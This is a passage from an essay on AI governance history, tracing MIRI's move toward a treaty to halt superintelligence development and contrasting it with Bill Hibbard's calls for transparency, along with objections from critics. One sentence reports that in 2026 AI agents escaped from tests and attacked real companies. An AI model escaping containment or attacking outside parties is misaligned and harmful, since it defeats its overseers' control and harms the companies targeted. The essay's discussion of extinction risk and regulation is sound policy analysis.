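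Yudkowsky's old doubts about regulators persisted. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Bourgon similarly expected regulators to have trouble telling when it was safe to continue. Hibbard's scheme would have required inspectors to recognise a safe design before licensing it. If they can't, a licence does little good, and someone who still wants government control has to ask for a ban. This explains how MIRI could come to accept state involvement without accepting Hibbard's proposal.

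MIRI also still believes that one successful attempt to build superintelligence, anywhere, could kill everyone. Its 2025 draft agreement takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its models, but notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway. In 2001 Yudkowsky would have taken this as proof that a ban could not work. The draft instead permits attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, if other measures have failed or there is no time for them.

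Yudkowsky's falling line, his picture of AI becoming easier to build each year, is still part of the argument. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling threefold a year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. They propose stopping the research that lowers the line, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it. But they concede that an entirely different kind of AI might need far less computing, which would bring back the 2001 concern about a lone hacker, and that the agreement would then probably fail.

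### Objections to the halt

In 2026, MIRI's website still calls for stopping AI development "altogether" until someone has solved alignment. In an October interview, Soares put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 50 percent. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that he asked governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

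Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security firm Gladstone AI, take the danger seriously but do not think a treaty will happen. They told Liron Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. They also said the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped. They expect the two presidents to reach a deal directly after an AI disaster that kills many people.

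MIRI had answered the political objection that May by arguing that many policies look impossible until opinion suddenly shifts. It did not expect governments to sign the full agreement at once. It suggested that the United States and China could begin by jointly promising not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. To verify compliance, it proposed that inspectors visit the chips in person, as American and Soviet inspectors visited missile sites. That would work for large data centres, but it is less convincing for a government determined to hide a small one. The Harrises' emergency deal would have the same weakness, and it also depends on people surviving the first great disaster.

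Others object to the power a ban would require. Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, criticised an October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that Ball argued any practical version of the statement "would not feel nice to sign". Bourgon was due to debate a ban with Ball at Yale in 2026, but a travel delay kept Ball away, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

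Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse the power to control chips centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that without a halt, a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with very little public oversight. If it obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Hibbard gave much the same warning in 2003, and Yudkowsky dismissed it.

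However, the agreement would not satisfy Hibbard's demand for consent. Its council would at first consist of the United States and China, only one of which has an elected government, and either could veto any change. A reader on the website LessWrong complained that the draft had no exit plan. In *New report*, another reader replied that the council could change the rules when the time came, but this would require both countries to agree that superintelligence had become safe.

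Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the case for the halt itself. As their title indicates, they think no evidence could count against the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book. Soares sees the incidents of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies, as signs that he is right. The incidents show that developers can't reliably control their systems, but they are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares would answer that nobody should wait for better evidence, because the first clear proof might be fatal.

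### Hibbard's later views

Hibbard kept asking for openness while MIRI moved towards a ban. According to his notes page, he published an article calling for more transparent AI development in 2015 and a petition the next year. In 2017 he asked for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that researchers had drawn up at a conference, to include transparency about the purpose and means of advanced systems. That September he wrote to *The New York Times* about how to regulate AI, but the paper did not print his letter. In 2023 the *Times* and *The Guardian* both turned down an article he had written on transparency. In June 2025 he noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was now advocating transparency too.

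Hibbard still worried more about the people who owned AI than about AI escaping human control. In 2017 he wrote that he most feared political propaganda that used AI to influence voters. In 2020 he proposed policies on how people may use information-processing equipment, aiming to preserve human freedom as machines became more intelligent.

Hibbard and MIRI now both want governments to control AI, but they disagree about secrecy. Under the 2025 agreement, the results of official tests on new models would be secret by default, and nobody could share prohibited research. MIRI cites the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. In 2005, Hibbard warned the Institute that the government might force it to keep its work secret.
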